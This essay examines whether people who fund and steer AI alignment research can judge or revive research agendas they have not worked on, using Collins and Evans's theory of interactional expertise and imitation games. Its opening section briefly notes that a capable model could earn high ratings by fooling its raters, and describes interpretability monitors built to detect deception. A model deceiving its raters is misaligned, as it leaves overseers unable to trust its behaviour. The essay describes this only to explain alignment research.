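# Interactional and contributory expertise among those who fund and steer AI alignment research

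## Alignment research agendas and the people who choose among them

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. Foundations, governments and AI companies fund it, and they rely on a fairly small number of people to decide which lines of research get the money. None of these people can have worked on more than a few of the dozens of lines they choose between. How much that limits them probably depends on whether they are judging the quality of a line of research, keeping it going, or restarting it after everyone has left.

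The alignment problem exists because developers train an AI model rather than write its behaviour line by line. In one standard method, people rate the model's answers, and developers adjust the model towards answers that score well. The trained model usually behaves well in the situations people have checked. There is less evidence about how it behaves in other situations, and a capable enough model could earn high ratings by fooling the raters. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), a call for technical research from the largest funder in the field, gives this risk as one example of a wider weakness in current safety techniques, many of which work only while the AI cannot outsmart the people overseeing it. The Alignment Project, a research fund led by the UK government's AI Security Institute, also expects today's methods to fall short for future systems.

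### What a research agenda is

Researchers rarely work on alignment as a whole. They work within research agendas, which are linked sets of problems, methods and assumptions that a group pursues over years. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the third in a series of annual surveys, sorts the field into about 70 agendas, though the reviewers admit that the boundaries are loose. Similar methods, similar aims or a circle of collaborators around one leader can hold an agenda together. Some agendas are tightly organised, while others, like the everyday work of making commercial models behave better, occupy hundreds of people and have no leader. In *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), the reviewers called the agenda "an odd unit", partly because it leaves out exploratory work that has no manifesto.

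Agent foundations is a mathematical theory of ideal reasoners. Its researchers ask what an agent is, what it would mean for an agent to be aligned, and which conditions any safe design has to meet. For instance, before an AI system rewrites its own code, it would need grounds for trusting that the new version will still pursue the original goals, even though the new version may be the better reasoner. Researchers try to work out what those grounds could be, mostly with definitions and proofs. They hope engineers will eventually be able to use the theory to build a system that stays safe while it changes itself.

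Debate is a way of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisor. A person poses a question, two AI systems give opposing answers, and each defends its own answer and attacks the other's. A judge picks the winner, and training rewards that system. The method depends on a true claim being easier, in the limit, to defend convincingly than a false one. If it is, systems that learn to win will learn to argue for the truth, and the judge can rely on the outcome even when unable to check the answer alone. Researchers don't yet know how well this works with real judges, who tire and make mistakes, so the agenda needs experiments as well as proofs.

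Interpretability means reading a model's internal workings. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, passes them through many layers of arithmetic and turns the result back into text. Interpretability researchers look for patterns in those numbers that go with particular concepts, such as deception or refusal. If they found a reliable pattern for deception, a developer could run a cheap monitor that detects it even when the model's visible answer looks fine. Researchers run many small experiments on existing models, and far more people do this work than work on the theory. Arb Research estimates that 50 to 100 people work full time on monitoring concepts inside models, which is only one branch of interpretability, and that 1 to 10 work on the problem of systems that rewrite themselves.

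### How an agenda goes dormant

A dormant agenda is one that few or no people are working on but that nobody has refuted. Researchers also often leave a line of work for good reasons, which does not make it dormant in this sense. In 2025, for example, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a model's internal activity into separate readable features, and gave the tool a lower priority because its results on practical tasks had disappointed them.

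Agent foundations lost people differently, when its best-known team lost the support of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian nonprofit where it worked. In June 2024, having turned towards persuading governments and the public to halt frontier AI development, MIRI (2024) announced that it was parting ways with the team. Its leaders had considered giving the researchers a new focus or hosting them as an independent group with separate funding, but decided against both. In the comments on the announcement, a staff member explained that the leaders did not have enough hope in the work to keep supporting it, though he still thought it was good on balance that the work existed. MIRI had judged an earlier programme similarly. In December 2020 Nate Soares, then its director, wrote that a research push from 2017 had "largely failed". MIRI later recalled that he meant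 he and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. These judgements about the programmes' prospects deserve some weight because they came from people who knew the work well, but they do not refute it.

MIRI expected the team's members to continue as independent researchers, and several tried. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (August 2024), Abram Demski wrote that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet secured funding. MIRI's decision process, followed by grant applications and job hunting, had taken up much of his research time that year. A new umbrella group applied for money on behalf of several former members and received only small amounts. By December, the 2024 edition of the *Shallow review* had put MIRI's agent foundations work in its "Graveyard", noting that some of the people were continuing alignment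 work elsewhere. A year later, the next edition listed agent foundations as an active agenda with ten recent outputs. The team had ended and the agenda had thinned out, without quite going dormant. In the smallest agendas, a few departures would be enough to make an agenda dormant. Arb Research counts three full-time people on the learning-theoretic agenda, a related attempt at a mathematical theory of intelligent agents.

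Fashion also influences which agendas researchers choose, though less openly. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call listed 21 research areas, with a star beside its favourites and a dagger beside a few that applicants would do better to avoid. Researchers choosing what to do next can see those preferences too. Money could also run out for many agendas at once. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely it is that the leading AI companies will lose about 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years, and suspected that the big safety donors hold much of their wealth in AI. One commenter passed on an AI model's estimate of 10 per cent and would have guessed higher, if anything.

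A funder would want to keep a neglected agenda available mostly as insurance. If the favoured approaches fail, someone will need another one, possibly in a hurry. In the same 2025 call, Open Philanthropy acknowledged an "important and salient possibility" that no approach under discussion would be enough to align superintelligent systems, meaning systems far beyond human ability. A commenter on MIRI's announcement made the related argument that AI systems may at some point greatly speed up theoretical research, and that this kind of theory should be ready when they do. But researchers who maintain a backup are not working on the main plan, and some agendas lie dormant because the people who understood them best stopped believing in them. Despite its own warning about current approaches, Open Philanthropy put a dagger beside new approaches to aligning superintelligence and set a high bar for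 funding them.

### Tacit and codified knowledge

An agenda may not stay available just because its papers do. The papers hold its codified knowledge, meaning what has been recorded in papers, proofs, code or instructions. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but have not written down. A bread recipe codifies the amounts of flour and water and the kneading time, but the baker's feel for when the dough has been kneaded enough is tacit. Some tacit knowledge could be written down if anyone took the trouble, such as the fact that a particular oven runs hot on the left, and some perhaps could not.

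Research also involves both kinds of unwritten knowledge. An interpretability team may publish its code without saying which settings it tried and dropped, or how an experienced member tells a real pattern in a model from an artefact of the method. The team could list the abandoned settings in an afternoon, but the ability to recognise artefacts is much harder to pass on and may come only with practice.

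Something similar seems to happen in pure theory. In a recollection reprinted by Arb Research, Demski says he had been giving roughly the same talk for a year when a conversation about it with Scott Garrabrant, another member of the MIRI team, suddenly felt concrete and useful to his own research. He later thought the conversation had not been so different from their earlier ones. A transcript of the talk would not show what had changed between them over that year.

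### Grantmakers, policy staff and generalist strategists

Much of what happens to an agenda depends on people outside it. Grantmakers investigate possible grants and recommend which ones a foundation or donor should make. Policy staff design public programmes and rules. One such programme, the Alignment Project, is a fund of over £27 million backed by public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia and by companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. It offers grants of up to £1 million, and sometimes more. The people who design such a fund must decide what counts as alignment research and whom to ask for advice. A board of researchers, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser, guides the Alignment Project's research focus.

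A generalist strategist compares many agendas and advises on priorities without doing the research in most of them. The annual surveys are an example. The people at Arb Research write that they are specialists in almost none of what they cover and spent only about two hours on each entry, though they also asked 50 technical researchers for a quick check. They used only public information, mainly papers and blog posts, so a funder who relies on the survey is relying on the codified part of the field's knowledge. The roles of strategist and grantmaker overlap a good deal in practice, as when a grantmaker writes a memo on which areas to prioritise.

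Passive grantmaking, one of the two modes in which grantmakers work, means evaluating proposals that arrive. In Open Philanthropy's 2025 call, applicants first sent a 300-word expression of interest. If the staff liked it, they asked for a research plan and a budget. For a small grant, they expected to need little more than a short video call before deciding. The funder still shapes the proposals it receives, because applicants write towards its published list of topics. The staff warned that this list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with".

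Active grantmaking means defining a project and finding people to carry it out. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), an update by Emily Oehlsen, president of Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), describes this as part of the staff's job and says that they try to help create missing organisations that they think should exist.

A lot of grantmaking falls between interactional and contributory expertise. Mendel (2025), in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, reports spending most of his time trying to attract better applications by writing calls for proposals, pitching agendas to promising researchers and steering applicants. One researcher asked him for $10,000 of computing time. After several conversations in which Mendel pressed for bigger plans, the request became a $1 million grant. The recipients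 later founded a company that works on mathematically verifying software.

Passive and active grantmaking differ greatly when a research agenda is dormant. Nobody is left to submit a proposal, so a purely passive grantmaker will never see one. A funder who wants to revive the agenda has to define the work and look for people to do it, without an applicant to explain what the work is.

### The size of the funding field

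According to a very rough count from March 2026, there are 30 to 60 full-time posts worldwide for investigating and recommending AI safety grants, or 70 to 90 including programme leaders and advisers. AI safety is wider than alignment, and most funding figures cover all of it, including areas such as security and policy. The sums these people handle have grown very fast. According to Mendel, the grants of Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team rose from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025, or nearly $50 million for each of the three grant investigators it had that year.

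In May 2026 Coefficient Giving expected to make about $1 billion in AI grants that year. Its September update reported commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 across technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field). It was on track to commit over $1 billion to these areas in 2026, with $352 million in August alone.

The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest from August, gives best guesses for the other funders as well. The largest are these:

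| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | $1bn | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to major donors | $60m | $350m | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250m | 2 |
| Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit | $30m | $100m | 8 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, backed by Jaan Tallinn | $35m | $30m | 8 |

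The staff column covers more roles than the March count. The bulletin's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving comes from public grant listings, so it differs from the organisation's own. With the smaller funders included, the total rises from roughly $550 million in 2025 to about $1.8 billion in 2026, with some double counting. Funding may grow further, since Anthropic listed on the stock market in autumn 2026, and KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company's seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their equity.

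Decisions have also become quicker, and fewer people make each one. A typical grant at Coefficient Giving now needs active approval from one person besides the investigator. The organisation approved $10 million towards an institute for mathematicians 12 days after the first conversation about it. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by the debate researcher Geoffrey Irving.

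With about 70 agendas and a handful of investigators, grantmakers will usually be deciding about work they have never done. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish people who can do a field's work from people who have only learned to talk about it fluently, and for most of the field a grantmaker will at best be in the second group. Such a person might still be able to judge an agenda, by telling good work in it from bad. Could they also preserve one, by keeping enough of its knowledge and people together that it could continue, or restart one, by getting productive research going again after a lapse?

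## Interactional and contributory expertise: definitions and tests

Harry Collins first interviewed physicists in 1972 about gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space from events such as the collision of two black holes. From the mid-1990s he went to almost every conference the physicists held and spent more time with them than with other sociologists. In *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, a chapter of his book on the first detection, Collins (2017) recalls talking physics with them over coffee, lunch and dinner, and doing it rather well. He could not do a calculation, contribute to a paper or help build the detectors. He called his ability to discuss the physics without doing it "interactional expertise", and he and his Cardiff University colleague Evans built a theory of expertise around it.

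### What the two terms mean

Collins and Evans first defined interactional and contributory expertise in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002). They had in mind a sociologist who begins studying a science knowing nothing about it. Interactional expertise was "enough expertise to interact interestingly with participants and carry out a sociological analysis", and contributory expertise was enough to contribute to the science itself. Their 2007 book *Rethinking Expertise* redefined interactional expertise as "expertise in the language of a specialism in the absence of expertise ...", which dropped the requirement that practitioners find the interaction interesting.

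Read literally, the new wording implied that practitioners lack interactional expertise in their own fields, although they obviously speak the language. Collins corrected this in 2011 by counting every contributory expert as having interactional expertise too (in a latent form, if they explain things badly) and calling someone who has only the language a special interactional expert. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte (2015), two sociologists in the same tradition, restate the scheme in *Bringing tacit knowledge back to contributory and interactional expertise*. They define expertise in general as mastery of the tacit knowledge of a domain of practice, interactional expertise as mastery of the domain's language, and contributory expertise as the ability to take part competently in its practices.

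Contributory expertise doesn't depend on formal qualifications. After the Chernobyl disaster, radioactive fallout landed on the hills of Cumbria in northern England, and government scientists had to decide what to do about the sheep. The local farmers knew a good deal about how sheep and rainwater behave on those hills, in some respects more than the scientists did. Collins and Evans therefore count the farmers as contributory experts.

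A person can do useful work in a laboratory without being a contributory expert in its science. Duarte studied laboratories that reconstruct past climates, where technicians can wash sediment cores and prepare samples for measurement without understanding the theory. Interpreting the results requires knowledge of how the data were produced and of the Earth's history. In this field, only contributions that require knowing the field's language earn authorship of a paper.

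*Rethinking Expertise* ranks several levels of knowledge below interactional expertise, and *Spot the physicist*, the Physics World review of the book, goes through the ranking. The lowest is "beer-mat" knowledge, which is enough for a pub quiz. Next is the knowledge gained from serious journalism and popular books, and above that is knowledge of the original research papers, which Collins and Evans call primary source knowledge. A person with beer-mat knowledge of AI debate could describe the set-up in a sentence. A person with primary source knowledge could explain the proofs and experiments in the published papers, but might still not know which of those papers debate researchers have quietly stopped relying on.

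Learning more than the papers contain requires spending time with practitioners. A newcomer starts by asking them interview questions, moves on to discussing the work with them, and eventually converses freely. By then the practitioners are usually curious about what the newcomer knows, because he or she can tell them what others in the field are thinking. Collins once said this takes "months or years", though his own immersion took closer to a decade.

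### Separating language from practice

The theory rests on what Collins and Evans (2015) call the separation principle in *Expertise Revisited I*. A group's understanding of its world comes from what its members do together and how they talk about it. If nobody had ever played tennis, there would be no language of tennis to learn. But once players have created that language, an individual can learn it from them and come to understand tennis without ever playing.

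Understanding a practice in this sense is different from practising. Conversation alone will not teach anyone to return a fast serve, but it might teach them enough about returning one that their technical judgements are as good as the players' own. Their answers to questions are evidence of this understanding, but they would have to return a serve to show the skill. By "language", Collins and Evans mean a practice language, which grows up around a particular practice. A glossary would not be enough to learn one, because speaking it involves tacit knowledge of what to say, when to say it and what everyone takes for granted.

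Collins explains the point with the example of a talking lion. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote that we would not understand one, because its way of life is so different from ours. Lions' knees don't bend as ours do, so a society of lions would not talk about chairs. But Collins thinks that a lion cub that could speak and was brought up among people could learn to talk about chairs perfectly well, because the people around it would sit on them.

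The real case behind this thought experiment is Madeleine, a woman the neurologist Oliver Sacks described as almost totally disabled from birth but completely fluent in speech. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus held that computers would never be intelligent in a human way without bodies to move around in, and the AI researcher Douglas Lenat offered Madeleine as a counterexample. Dreyfus and another philosopher, Evan Selinger, replied that Madeleine did have a body, with a front and a back, and could build on that. Collins (2004), in *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, argues that a community's language depends on the kind of bodies its members have, but that an individual can learn the language without having that kind of body. Even if Dreyfus and Selinger are right that some minimal body is necessary, a very minimal one seems to be enough, which would leave most of Collins's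 claim intact.

Madeleine is still weak evidence because, as Collins and Evans admit, Sacks was writing for another purpose and is not a reliable source on this question. Later work on colour is more helpful. Judy Kim and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University compared 20 people who had been blind from birth with 19 sighted people. As Barratt (2021) reports in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*, they concluded that blind people gain a rich understanding of colour through language alone, and that it goes beyond isolated facts such as bananas being yellow.

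### The strong interactional hypothesis

The separation principle leaves open how much expertise someone can gain through language alone. An extreme answer, the strong interactional hypothesis, is that a special interactional expert can in principle become so fluent that no language-only test would distinguish them from a practitioner.

Collins and Evans call this a bold conjecture, a term from the philosopher Karl Popper for a strong claim made so that people will try hard to refute it and learn from the attempt. They didn't really believe it themselves. In 2007 they began testing people who had been blind from a very early age, expecting to find where the hypothesis failed, and were surprised when they didn't. They have since said that it needs modifying for some conditions present from birth, because these affect early brain development.

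The hypothesis is hard to confirm or refute. A defender can say that someone who fails a test never had the chance to become as fluent as possible, and a critic can say that someone who passes must have picked up some of the practice along the way. Collins and Evans concede that both objections are hard to rule out. The hypothesis also describes only what someone could achieve "in principle" through talk alone. Even if it is true, a grantmaker with a few hours a month for each agenda may get nowhere near that level.

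Rodrigo Ribeiro, a former collaborator of Collins and Evans, found that people who are more deeply immersed in the practical side of a job tend to understand it better, which seems to count against their view. Collins and Evans reply that this is to be expected, because people who spend more time on the practical work also hear more talk about it. His findings therefore can't separate the effect of doing from the effect of talking. To do that, a researcher would have to compare people with the same hours of conversation but different amounts of hands-on work.

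I think the reply successfully defends the hypothesis, but it offers less reassurance to people who want to rely on interactional expertise. If people usually pick up a field's language while doing its work, those who don't do the work will usually miss much of the language. Collins and Evans partly accept this, and suggest that researchers start by assuming that people must be immersed in a practice to be immersed in its language, then try to disprove it.

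### Imitation games

In an imitation game, a judge questions a practitioner and a pretender and tries to tell which is which. Alan Turing based his test for machine intelligence on a parlour game of this kind, in which men and women pretended to be each other. Collins had a practical reason for testing people through conversation. Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) quotes him pointing out that technical decisions are often debated in committees. Funders make grant decisions in much the same way.

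Collins and Evans ran their first games on interactional expertise in 2004, with colour blindness and perfect pitch. Colour-blind people spend their lives among people who see colours and talk about them, so they should be good at pretending to see colours. People without perfect pitch, the ability to name a note on hearing it, provide a contrast because most of them rarely hear anyone discuss what it is like. In *Experiments with interactional expertise*, Collins, Evans and colleagues (2006) report that, overall, judges could not distinguish practitioners from pretenders who were well socialised in the group's language, but could pick out pretenders who were not.

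In the games on blindness, a judge, an honest player and a pretender sat apart and exchanged text messages. The judge made up the questions, typically six to eight. In one version, the judge and the honest player were blind and a sighted person pretended to be blind. In the other, the judge and the honest player were sighted and a blind person pretended to see. The blind pretenders did much better than the sighted ones. This fits the theory, since blind people spend their lives hearing sighted people talk, while most sighted people seldom talk with blind people.

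Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021), an independent group, later ran a more tightly controlled version, with less clear-cut results. In *The Modified Imitation Game*, they explain that some of the original participants had played several roles, though the analysis treated every result as independent, and that judges who wrote their own questions had made some games harder than others. In the new version, eight blind and eight sighted people each described crossing a busy street, once honestly and once pretending to belong to the other group. 46 blind judges, 136 sighted judges and 39 sighted specialists who teach blind people to get around decided whether each of the 32 descriptions was genuine.

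The researchers measured the judges' ability with a score called d′, which is zero for guessing and rises as judges get better at telling genuine from fake. Blind judges scored 0.94 at spotting sighted people who pretended to be blind. Sighted judges scored 0.67 at spotting blind people who pretended to see, clearly above chance, although the researchers had expected them to do no better than chance. So a lifetime among sighted people had not made the blind pretenders indistinguishable from them. This counts against the strong interactional hypothesis but doesn't refute it, because the judges read a single short monologue and couldn't ask questions, and there were only eight pretenders.

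The specialists' results may matter more to people who work alongside a field. The specialists averaged 13 years in the job and scored 0.68 at spotting sighted pretenders, against 0.44 for students who had little contact with blind people. The difference was in the expected direction but was not statistically significant. Years of professional contact probably helped, though less than one might have hoped.

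### Collins as a gravitational-wave physicist

Collins took part in the best-known game. A gravitational-wave physicist emailed seven technical questions to him and to another physicist in the field. Nine other gravitational-wave physicists read both sets of answers, knowing that one was from Collins, and tried to identify his. Seven could not tell, and two picked Collins as the real physicist. *Nature* reported the result in 2006 under a headline about a sociologist fooling the judges, but Collins insists that it was no hoax and that he understood what he was saying.

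Seven of the judges couldn't decide, which is weaker evidence than if they had chosen wrongly. Still, no judge identified him, and being a well-read sociologist was not enough to answer the questions. Evans also took the test and failed. According to Plaisance and Kennedy (2014), in *A Pluralistic Approach to Interactional Expertise*, Evans knew a lot about the subject but had never immersed himself among the physicists.

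The rules helped Collins in some ways. They banned mathematical and algebraic questions. Nobody asked personal questions, such as who had supervised his doctorate, and the organisers edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style, so the judges had to concentrate on the substance. Most of these rules keep irrelevant clues out of the test, but the ban on mathematics is more contentious. Collins and Evans defend it by arguing that physicists don't do mathematics while they talk in meetings or judge grant proposals, and that many hardly need it at all. The reviewer in Physics World found this so unlikely that he or she asked an experimental gravitational-wave physicist, who said that mathematics was central to the work. The ban would exclude even more of agent foundations, where the results are often proofs.

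Around 2015 Collins played again, because he had been going to only about one meeting a year and suspected that his expertise had faded. A Cardiff physicist set eight new questions. This time three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from their department, and two social scientists who knew Collins's work answered them as well. Markers gave each answer between one and four points without knowing who had written it, so the total could range from 8 to 32. These are the average totals:

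| Who answered | Marked by four gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by two social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by two other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Social scientists who knew his work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |

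The physicists scored Collins two points below their colleagues, a gap that could easily be due to chance with so few people. He scored six points above the astronomers and astrophysicists, who had scientific training and worked down the corridor from the specialists. The best of them had learned about gravitational waves from seminars, semi-popular articles and papers read for peer review and policy committees. A conscientious grantmaker might learn about a research agenda in roughly the same way, yet the specialists found their answers only a little better than unconvincing.

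The markers' performance is just as relevant to grantmakers, who spend more time assessing answers than giving them. Collins's marks separated the specialists from everyone else by at least ten points. The two social scientists who did not know his work gave all four groups about the same mark. Two physicists from other specialties, who marked the answers later, did little better on average, although one put Collins well below the gravitational-wave physicists. Collins wondered whether that marker had noticed something about his style.

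His own marking also showed where he had lost touch with the field. He gave the physicists low marks for their answers on why a future detector should go underground, because he thought that wind and changes in air density were the main problem. That had been the standard view ten years earlier, but the field had since decided that tiny seismic ripples in the ground mattered more.

Both games are evidence that an outsider can understand a field well enough to discuss it with specialists and recognise a good answer. They don't show that Collins could have done the physics, and they can't quite establish the strong interactional hypothesis, even for this one field, because he spent years around laboratories and may have learned some things by watching. He also had far more time for one field than anyone choosing among 70 alignment agendas can have.

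### Who counts as an interactional expert

The philosopher Kathryn Plaisance and her co-author Eric Kennedy think the imitation game has become too important and want to return to the 2002 definition, under which an interactional expert is someone who can interact interestingly with practitioners. Their main example is the American AIDS activists who learned the language of medical research and persuaded researchers to change how they ran drug trials. The activists might well have failed an imitation game, because they criticised the medical establishment and did not talk like people with doctorates. Collins had a doctorate and a university job, so it was easier for him to sound like a physicist. Plaisance and Kennedy think the activists were valuable because they saw things differently from the researchers, and that a test that rewards sounding the same would miss this.

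Collins and Evans reply that they never required anyone to pass an imitation game. Most of their games compare groups rather than assess individuals, and they agree that a real game may set an impossibly high standard. But they object to the broader definition, which they think would lead to "interactional expertise lite". Their example is parents who refused the MMR vaccine for fear that it caused autism. These parents had strong views, a great deal at stake, and could hold an interesting conversation, but they lacked the expertise to judge whether the vaccine was safe.

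The two sides are closer than this makes them sound, since Plaisance and Kennedy also want interactional experts to learn the language by immersion. They disagree mostly about what the concept is for. Plaisance and Kennedy hope to bring useful outsiders into science, while Collins and Evans also want to be able to keep some people out. A funder has reason to care about both aims, because a grantmaker who improves a research plan by asking a good naive question may still be unable to tell which of two plans is better.

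In the same 2015 paper, Collins and Evans suggest four checks for anyone who claims interactional expertise:

1. Could the person pass an imitation game, or at least an imaginary one under ideal conditions? If not, which questions would they fail, and would those failures undermine the work they need the expertise for?
2. How much time have they spent in conversation with the core group of researchers?
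3. Does the definition they are using ever exclude anybody? In particular, would it exclude the typical MMR parent?
4. Do they know, without a formal explanation, which publications in the field are credible?

The first check is less strict than it looks, because Collins and Evans expect most people to admit that they would fail it. The important thing is where they would fail. A grantmaker who could discuss an agenda's aims and rivals but not its proof techniques might be able to compare it with other agendas, but would need help with a technical proposal. For the second check, Collins and Evans offer a rough scale, from the lifelong immersion of blind people in the sighted world, through Collins's ten years, to the one or two years of an ordinary sociological fieldworker. They set no minimum, but want people to state how long they have been immersed.

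Their standard example for the fourth check concerns Joseph Weber, a physicist whose early claims to have detected gravitational waves set off the controversy that Collins began studying in 1972. In 1996 Weber and a co-author published a paper linking those old signals to bursts of gamma rays from space. To an outsider, the work looked as if it might win a Nobel Prize. When Collins asked the physicists about the paper, he found that he was the only person who had read it. Weber's credibility had fallen so low that the others felt no need to. Nothing in the text indicated this, and the paper passed a major preprint server's automated screening when Collins and his colleagues tested it in 2015.

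Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) return to this skill in *Large language models eroding science understanding*. They set up two chatbots on GPT-5.1, gave each ten fringe physics papers and told them to treat the papers as authoritative. The chatbots produced fluent answers that physicists mostly marked between zero and two out of ten. Because the chatbots were following instructions, this is poor evidence about what AI models can judge for themselves. It does show that a reader can learn little from an answer's fluency about the quality of its sources.

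The fourth check is a problem for anyone interested in dormant agendas. It rewards people for knowing what a field ignores, but a field may ignore a line of work because it is bad or because its best-known supporters have moved on. Someone who has fully absorbed the field's habits will tend to pass over both kinds. To tell them apart, they would have to know why people stopped reading the work, as Collins did with Weber.

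### Papers, people and the blurred boundary

Goddiksen (2014), in *Clarifying interactional and contributory expertise*, finds the distinction useful but complains of "substantial inconsistencies and unnecessary vagueness" in how Collins and Evans use it. For example, Goddiksen argues that they conflate speaking a community's language fairly well with answering questions so well that nobody can tell you from a member, which Goddiksen calls imitational expertise. Goddiksen also doubts that learners need so much contact with practitioners. Science students learn a lot of a field's language from teaching assistants and exercises, and Goddiksen thinks someone could in principle gain a basic interactional expertise from the published literature alone.

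This would let funders keep up with an agenda by reading. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte grant that the definitions have shifted over the years and that a beginner's command of the language can be useful, but they distinguish three kinds of tacit knowledge. The first is knowledge that people could write down but haven't, such as the trick that solves a textbook problem. The second is bodily skill, which a person could in theory acquire alone by practising. The third belongs to a community and includes its sense of which problems are worth solving and which papers are out of date. They argue that people can only get this third kind by spending time in the community, and that those who rely on reading are more likely to misjudge what matters.

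Their argument is partly true by definition, because they define interactional expertise as something acquired through immersion. Weber's paper gives the argument some independent support, because nobody could have learned from the paper itself that physicists were ignoring it. But a community could write down more of this kind of knowledge. If alignment researchers published frank notes on which results they no longer trusted, and why, an outsider who only read would be at less of a disadvantage.

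Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016) write in *Expertise revisited II* that they still cannot say where interactional expertise ends and contributory expertise begins in a field such as literary criticism, where the work is talk and writing. Peer reviewers and committee members are another hard case, because their expertise is mainly interactional but they clearly contribute to the science. Collins and his colleagues suspect that the problem is irritating for philosophers but harmless in practice. The problem matters more for conceptual alignment research such as agent foundations, where much of the work is proposing definitions, arguing about them and noticing what they leave out. A grantmaker who can discuss that work well enough to find a real gap in an argument may already be contributing to it, even if they could never write the proofs.

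## What grantmakers, policy staff and generalist strategists know

Suppose a grantmaker who used to do interpretability research has to decide on a proposal in agent foundations. She has never contributed to agent foundations, but unlike Collins among the physicists, she has done technical research in a neighbouring field and has seen promising results fail. A colleague who checks the applicant's budget may know nothing about either field and still improve the decision. Neither of them fits well into the categories of interactional and contributory expertise. Collins and Evans had the same trouble classifying the managers of large physics projects, and they and their colleagues added further categories to deal with it.

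### Managing a science without having practised it

Collins and Sanders (2007), in *They give you the keys and say 'drive it!'*, use interviews with two directors of large scientific projects to discuss a problem managers face. A new director has to make technical decisions about sciences they have never contributed to, and the scientists who do contribute have to accept those decisions. Collins and Sanders think directors manage this by combining interactional expertise with "referred" expertise, which they bring from another field. They suggest the same may be true of management in general.

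In their 2016 paper, Collins and colleagues split referred expertise in two. One kind, technical referred expertise, is specialist skill from one field applied in another, as when a particle physicist comes to work on gravitational waves. The physicist has to understand both fields, so he needs at least interactional expertise in the new one. A statistician hired to analyse a data set may not need that expertise. She can follow a formula agreed in advance without knowing what the experiment is for, because the scientists who hired her will fit the result into their work. Collins and colleagues call this contribution a deliverable. Their extreme case of outside help is the driver who brings the laboratory's heating fuel. The laboratory couldn't run without him, but nobody would consult him about the physics. They place ordinary management skills, such as accountancy and scheduling, somewhere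 between the statistician and the driver.

The need for technical referred expertise may not last. *Trading Zones Revisited* (2017) describes astrophysicists who joined the gravitational-wave community as emissaries from astrophysics and fitted in by learning to speak its language. This role made sense only while the two fields were distinct, and they began to merge once the detectors worked.

The Physics World reviewer of *Rethinking Expertise* thought that Collins and Evans had undervalued referred expertise. The reviewer argued that a professional physicist from another specialty would referee a gravitational-wave paper better than a sociologist who could pass an imitation game, because experience with mathematics, instruments and data carries over. Collins scored better than astronomers from other specialties, which gives some reason to doubt this, but the games banned mathematics, where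 the reviewer would expect the physicist to do best. The reviewer is probably right about proposals that depend on a proof, though a physicist from another specialty would have more trouble knowing which proofs researchers in the field still care about.

Even an outsider who can discuss a field fluently may be the wrong person to make decisions in it. In 2000 Collins had a heated argument with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, the American gravitational-wave detector. Collins and Evans reprint part of the transcript. LIGO had worked on a prototype with 40-metre arms and was building detectors with four-kilometre arms. Barish argued that the prototype was already quiet enough and that making the arms a hundred times longer would supply the rest of the sensitivity, so no unknown source of noise could be large enough to matter. Collins, drawing on the objections of a disaffected LIGO scientist,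 asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a way of building up more laser light that the big detectors would need. It had not, and Barish agreed that the new set-up could bring noise of its own, but he considered this a tedious engineering problem, not a fundamental one.

Collins had made a reasonable point, but it changed nothing. He later wrote that Barish had to act on his own judgement and take responsibility for it, whereas nothing depended on what Collins thought. Grantmakers are in a stranger position because a great deal depends on what they think, even though they usually understand a research agenda less well than Collins understood gravitational waves.

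### Judging the people behind a claim

The other half of referred expertise is referred discrimination, the skill of judging specialists, learned in one field and used in another. Collins and colleagues give the example of a manager who knows that scientists often insist that their favourite approach is simple and ready to use and that rival approaches will never work. A skilled manager knows when to discount such claims, even in a field whose technical content is new to them.

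Scientists also judge one another in this way. Suppose two laboratories try the same delicate experiment and only one finds an effect. That laboratory can always reply that the other did the work badly. Often the only sure sign of a well-run experiment is that it gives the right answer, which is what the two laboratories disagree about. To settle the matter, people fall back on what they know about each other. Gravitational-wave physicists considered whether they had worked with an experimenter before and found him honest, whether he had a history of failures, how he presented his results, how prestigious his university was, and even what his nationality was.

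Collins and colleagues call this domain-specific discrimination, and they think people acquire it only by immersion in the field. Its quality must vary a good deal. A researcher's history of failures is some evidence about their next experiment, but judging them by nationality is mostly prejudice. In agent foundations, the useful kind would include knowing whose proof sketches usually hold up when someone writes them out in full.

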